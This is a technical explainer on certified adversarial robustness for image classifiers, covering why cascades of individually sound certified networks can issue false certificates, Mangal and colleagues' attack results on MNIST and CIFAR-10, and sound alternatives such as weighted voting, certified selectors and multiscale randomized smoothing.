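Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, built cascades of networks trained for certification. Their training method penalises a network for inputs it can't certify, so strongly that many of the network's weights become zero and much of its capacity is unused. To compensate, they train several networks in turn. They train the first on all the training images, remove every image that it can certify at a chosen radius ε, train the next network on the images that remain, and repeat.

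To classify a new input, the cascade runs the networks in the same order and returns the answer of the first one that certifies the input at radius ε. If none does, Wong and colleagues' procedure returns no certificate. In the version that Mangal and colleagues analyse, the cascade returns the last network's answer without a certificate.

The cascades appeared to work well. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, Wong and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 63.6% for a cascade of ResNets, compared with 53.9% for a single one. Ordinary accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.1%. It can fall when the first network classifies an image correctly but can't certify it, and a later network then certifies the wrong class.

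### How true certificates produce a false one

Suppose the inputs are points on a line and ε is 0.5. Network 1 switches from "cat" to "dog" at −0.3, and network 2 does so at 0.6. Each network certifies an input only if its own boundary is more than 0.5 away, so both networks' certificates are sound.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dog, not certified | cat, certified | cat, certified |
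| 0.3 | dog, certified | cat, not certified | dog, certified |

The cascade's certificate at 0 guarantees "cat" from −0.5 to 0.5, but the cascade returns "dog" at 0.3. Each certified region contains the other's centre, so both certificates are false. The cascade certifies "cat" for every input below 0.1 and "dog" for every input above 0.2, each with a radius of 0.5, although the two classes are only 0.1 apart.

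Network 2 predicts "cat" at 0.3, as its certificate guarantees, but the cascade uses network 1 there. Putting network 2 first wouldn't help, since each of these two inputs has only one network that can certify it. Per-input noise also fails because the certificate describes a different classifier from the one that classifies the altered input.

Mangal and colleagues use this pattern to prove that a cascade of sound classifiers can be unsound. The proof needs only an input that only network 2 can certify and a nearby input that network 1 certifies as another class. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it only requires each network to be consistent with itself.

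### Searching inside the certified regions

Mangal and colleagues tested how often this happens with trained networks by attacking 15 of the cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each cascade contained two to seven networks of the same design. For every test image *x* that a cascade classified correctly and certified, they searched for an altered image *x*′ within ε of *x* that the cascade classified differently.

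The attack targets only the networks that disagree with the cascade at *x*, plus the last network, which can answer without a certificate. It can ignore the others because they cannot certify a different class at *x*′. Suppose the cascade and one of these networks both predict "cat" at *x*. If that network certified *x*′ as "dog", its region around *x*′ would contain *x*, so it would have to predict "dog" at *x* instead of "cat".

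For each target network, the attack changes the image in 100 small steps. It aims for a point where the target certifies its own class and no earlier network certifies anything. If the target is the last network, it only has to predict a different class. Running the certification method at every step would be slow, so the attack uses the class scores instead. It raises the target's score for the intended class and evens out each earlier network's class scores, because a network with nearly equal scores is usually too close to a boundary to certify. Finally, it runs the cascade on the altered image to check that the answer has changed.

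The table gives four of the results. The accuracy left is the share of test images that the cascade classified correctly and for which the attack failed.

| Cascade | Claimed certified accuracy | Certified images with a counterexample | Accuracy left | Certified accuracy of the best single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 (small network) | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% | 95.54% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 (large network) | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% | 43.96% |
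| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 (large network) | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% | 52.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 (large network) | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% | 50.26% |

In the first row, the cascade was robust on at most 11.17% of the images, while its best network alone was provably robust on 95.54%. The cascade's apparent certified accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than that network's.

The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. The accuracy left after the attack is an upper limit on the cascade's robustness, since a better attack might find more counterexamples, while the single network's certified accuracy is a lower limit on that network's robustness. The true figure for the ℓ∞ cascade could be above or below 52.65%. Mangal and colleagues write that the accuracy left is almost always lower than the best single network's certified accuracy, but their results show this for only 7 of the 15 cascades,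 all 7 on MNIST. Even so, the single network is the better choice for anyone who needs a guarantee, because a user of the cascade can't tell which of its certificates are true.

Replacing the certification method with class scores also weakens the attack. On one MNIST cascade with a radius of 0.3, 7.67% of the images withstood this faster version, while 4.93% withstood the full version. The full version took 4.34 minutes per batch of 32 images, compared with 0.06 minutes for the faster one.

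Checking whether the certified regions of test images overlap would have missed the problem on MNIST. Wong and colleagues report that the digits in the dataset are at least 3.24 apart in ℓ2. Two regions of radius 1.58 can meet only if their centers are at most 3.16 apart, so the regions around correctly classified digits of different classes can't overlap. Yet the attack found counterexamples inside 41% to 52% of the certified regions at this radius.

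### Why MNIST fared so much worse

Mangal and colleagues don't test why the MNIST cascades failed so much more often, but the number of networks can't be the main reason. In their results, an MNIST cascade of three large networks at radius 0.3 had counterexamples for 85.27% of its certified images, while a CIFAR-10 cascade of six networks (last row of the table) had them for only 2.70%.

The size of the radius probably matters more. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 25 steps out of 255, compared with 2 steps at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius. The attacker can stop the first network from certifying an image by moving the image within ε of that network's boundary, which is possible whenever the boundary is less than 2ε away. More images are likely to be that close when the radius is large. On CIFAR-10, raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 increased the share of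 certified images with a counterexample from about 11% to about 17%.

Wong and colleagues' training method may add to the problem. At radius 0.1, the first MNIST network can certify about 95% of the digits, so the later networks train only on the few that remain. They train on almost no ordinary digits, but they have to classify any that an attacker stops the first network from certifying. When the six networks in the first row of the table vote with equal weight, their accuracy is 61.68%, compared with 98.96% for the best network alone.

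This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack still succeeded on more than 85% of the certified images at radius 0.3, where the best MNIST network certifies less than 60% of the digits and leaves many more for the others to learn from. Mangal and colleagues also built cascades from networks trained independently on all the training images. They report the claimed scores of these cascades but no attack on them. Attacking them would show how much of the damage comes from training on the leftover images.

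### Voting instead of taking turns

A cascade could avoid conflicting certificates by issuing one only when all its networks agree on the class, and giving no answer when none of them can certify. If every network predicts "cat" at *x*, none of them can certify another class at any point within ε of *x*. An attacker might therefore push the cascade into giving no answer, but never into giving a different class inside a certified region. The drawback is that networks trained on examples left over from earlier ones often disagree, so the cascade would lose many certificates.

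Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting, which tolerates some disagreement. Each network has a fixed weight, the weights add up to 1, and the class with the most weight behind it wins, whether or not its votes are certified. The ensemble certifies "cat" at radius ε only if, for every other class *j*,

certified votes for "cat" > all uncertified votes + certified votes for *j*.

The condition allows for the worst case, in which every network that didn't certify its answer switches to the same rival class. The networks that certified their answers can't change their votes under any perturbation within ε. If "cat" would still win then, no perturbation within ε can change the result.

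Suppose an ensemble has five networks with equal weights. If three certify "cat", one certifies "dog" and one can't certify its answer, the ensemble certifies "cat" because 3/5 is greater than 1/5 + 1/5. If one of the three cat networks loses its certificate, the ensemble has to withhold its own because 2/5 is less than 1/5 + 2/5. In the two-network example on the line, the condition fails at both 0 and 0.3 because 1/2 is not greater than 1/2.

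Voting can certify more inputs than any of its members. Mangal and colleagues imagine 100 inputs and three networks, each of which correctly classifies and certifies 50 of them:

| Inputs | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | certified | – | certified |
| 26–50 | certified | certified | – |
| 51–75 | – | certified | certified |
| 76–100 | – | – | – |

Two of the three networks, a majority, certify each of the first 75 inputs, so the ensemble's certified accuracy is 75%. This is the maximum, because there are 150 certified votes in total and each input needs two. Voting depends on this overlap. If each network certified a different set of 33 inputs, a cascade's claimed certified accuracy would be 99%, but voting would certify nothing.

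So far, voting has not produced such a gain in practice. With the networks from Wong and colleagues' cascades, equal votes gave a certified accuracy of 0.01% on MNIST at radius 0.1, because the networks certify such different images. When Mangal and colleagues used a program to learn the weights, one network usually got more than 99% of the weight, so the ensemble only matched that network. The independently trained networks had the opposite problem, since they mostly certified the same images. No voting ensemble in these tests had a higher certified accuracy than the best single network, and every ensemble with equal votes had a lower one, as did 4 of the 23 with learned weights.

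Another option is to average the networks' class scores and certify the average as one large network. This is sound because the result is a single classifier. However, the certification method has to use the networks' weights or run them on many noisy copies of the input, because each network's answer and certificate for that input are not enough.

### Certifying the choice of network

A system can also choose one network for each input, provided that it certifies the choice. *Certify or Predict* (Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines a large, accurate "core" network with a smaller network trained for certification, and a selector decides which of them classifies the input. According to *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022), the system issues a certificate only if it can prove that, throughout the region, the selector chooses the certification network and that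 network gives the same answer.

The selector can be a separate network or an entropy test. Entropy measures how evenly the certification network spreads its confidence over the classes, and is low when one class dominates. If it is below a threshold, the system uses the certification network. eth-sri's *ACE*, the published code for the method, supports both kinds of selector. Its instructions recommend against trying to certify the core network, because large networks can rarely be certified without certified training. Images that go to the core network therefore usually get an answer but no certified region.

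On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, Mueller and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5% for their selector. The best single network in Mangal and colleagues' table for this radius has accuracies of 67.70% and 52.65%, respectively. The selector thus certifies about half as many correct predictions but makes far fewer mistakes on unaltered images.

Horváth and colleagues apply the idea to randomized smoothing by smoothing both the selector and the certification network. The certified radius is the smaller of the two radii, and each vote gets half of the failure probability. The dual randomized smoothing of Sun and colleagues does the same, except that its selector picks a noise level instead of a network.

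When the votes don't determine which network to use, the system returns an answer only if both networks agree on it. This is safe inside a certified region because the smoothed classifier gives the certified class there, so the networks can only agree on that class.

Changing the entropy threshold shifts the balance between accuracy and robustness without retraining. These are the results for ImageNet at σ = 0.5:

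| Threshold | Ordinary accuracy | Images certifiably sent to the smoothed classifier | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 78.0% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100% | 42.2% |

Apart from sampling and rounding errors, these certificates can't conflict. They all come from the same smoothed classifier, their radii are no larger than the ones it usually gives, and the core network's output is never used inside a certified region.

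### A cascade of noise levels

The choice of classifier can vary within a region if every classifier the system could choose there gives the same answer. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) uses this in the Multiscale method mentioned earlier, which is a sound cascade of smoothed classifiers. The method starts with the largest noise level and answers if one class gets more than half of the votes. Otherwise it tries the next smaller level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

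Suppose the cascade stops at noise level σ*ₖ* and answers "cat". An alteration could change the result in two ways. "Cat" could lose its majority at σ*ₖ*, or another class could gain a majority at a larger noise level, which would end the cascade earlier. The certified radius is the smaller of the distances at which these could first happen:

*R* = min(σ*ₖ*Φ⁻¹(*p*cat), the smallest σΦ⁻¹(1 − *p*ⱼ)),

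where *p*cat is the share of votes for "cat" at σ*ₖ*, and the second term covers every larger noise level σ and every other class *j*, with *p*ⱼ as that class's share at σ. The formula relies on the fact that a class's score, σΦ⁻¹(*p*), changes by at most the distance moved. Smaller noise levels don't matter, because the cascade never reaches them while "cat" keeps its majority at σ*ₖ*. If "cat" gains a majority at a larger noise level, the cascade stops earlier but gives the same answer.

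For example, suppose "cat" gets 45% of the votes and "dog" 40% at σ = 1.0, so the cascade moves on to σ = 0.5, where "cat" gets 98%. Ignoring sampling error, the usual radius at that level is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.98), or about 1.03. But "dog" could gain a majority at σ = 1.0 if the input moved by Φ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.25, so the certified radius is only 0.25. If no class other than "cat" had more than 10% at σ = 1.0, the radius would stay at 1.03. The larger noise level therefore reduces the certified radius least when no single wrong class gets many of its votes.

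The radius formula assumes that a class needs more than half of the votes. If the threshold is a higher share *p*₀, "cat" stops qualifying sooner, and the first term becomes σ*ₖ*(Φ⁻¹(*p*cat) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₀)). Jeong and Shin give this version in their proof. Their results are consistent with it, since no radius can exceed about 1.55 with *p*₀ = 0.95 and 10,000 votes, and they report zero certified accuracy at 1.75. The proof also has a minimum where there should be a maximum. Taken literally, this would rule out a positive radius whenever the cascade moves past the largest noise level, but the formula in the main text is correct.

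Because a certificate can depend on votes at several levels, Jeong and Shin divide the failure probability α by the number of levels the cascade has tried. This number depends on the random votes, so the overall chance of a false certificate could in principle exceed α. Dividing by the total number of levels for every input would prevent that.

On ImageNet, a cascade with noise levels σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 had a certified accuracy of 69.0% at radius 0, compared with 30.6% for σ = 1.0 alone. But at radius 0.5, the cascade's certified accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 61.4% for σ = 0.25 alone. At radius 2.0, the reported figures are 14.6% for the cascade and 12.6% for σ = 1.0 alone. The smaller noise levels can't have caused that gain, because 10,000 votes at σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above about 1.6.

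Some of the loss at small radii occurs because the cascade stops too early. If "cat" gets 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the cascade returns a radius of about 0.13, even if σ = 0.25 would have given 0.7. The answer at the largest noise level may also be wrong, in which case the cascade never uses the more accurate levels. Jeong and Shin reduce these confident errors by training the denoiser, the network that cleans each noisy copy, to produce more varied images when the classifier gets them wrong.

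They also describe a rule that avoids stopping early. It computes the votes at every noise level on the list and chooses the level with the largest radius, much as the per-input searches do. But the radius it certifies is half the gap between the winning class's score at the chosen level and the highest score of any other class at any level. The proof is the same as for a single noise level, because the same limit on how fast scores can change applies at every level.

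In the earlier example of a conflict on the line, the base classifier returns B between −0.5 and 0.5 and A elsewhere, and the noise levels are 0.1 and 2. At the point 2, A's best score is 2.34 and B's is −1.5, so the radius is 1.92 instead of 2.34. At 0, A scores 1.70 with the larger noise and B scores 0.49 with the smaller, so the system now returns A with a radius of 0.61. This removes the conflict, but the system no longer returns B at any point. The rule also needs a full set of votes at every level, so three levels take three times as much computation as one, whereas the cascade took about 1.5 times as long as a single level on CIFAR-10.
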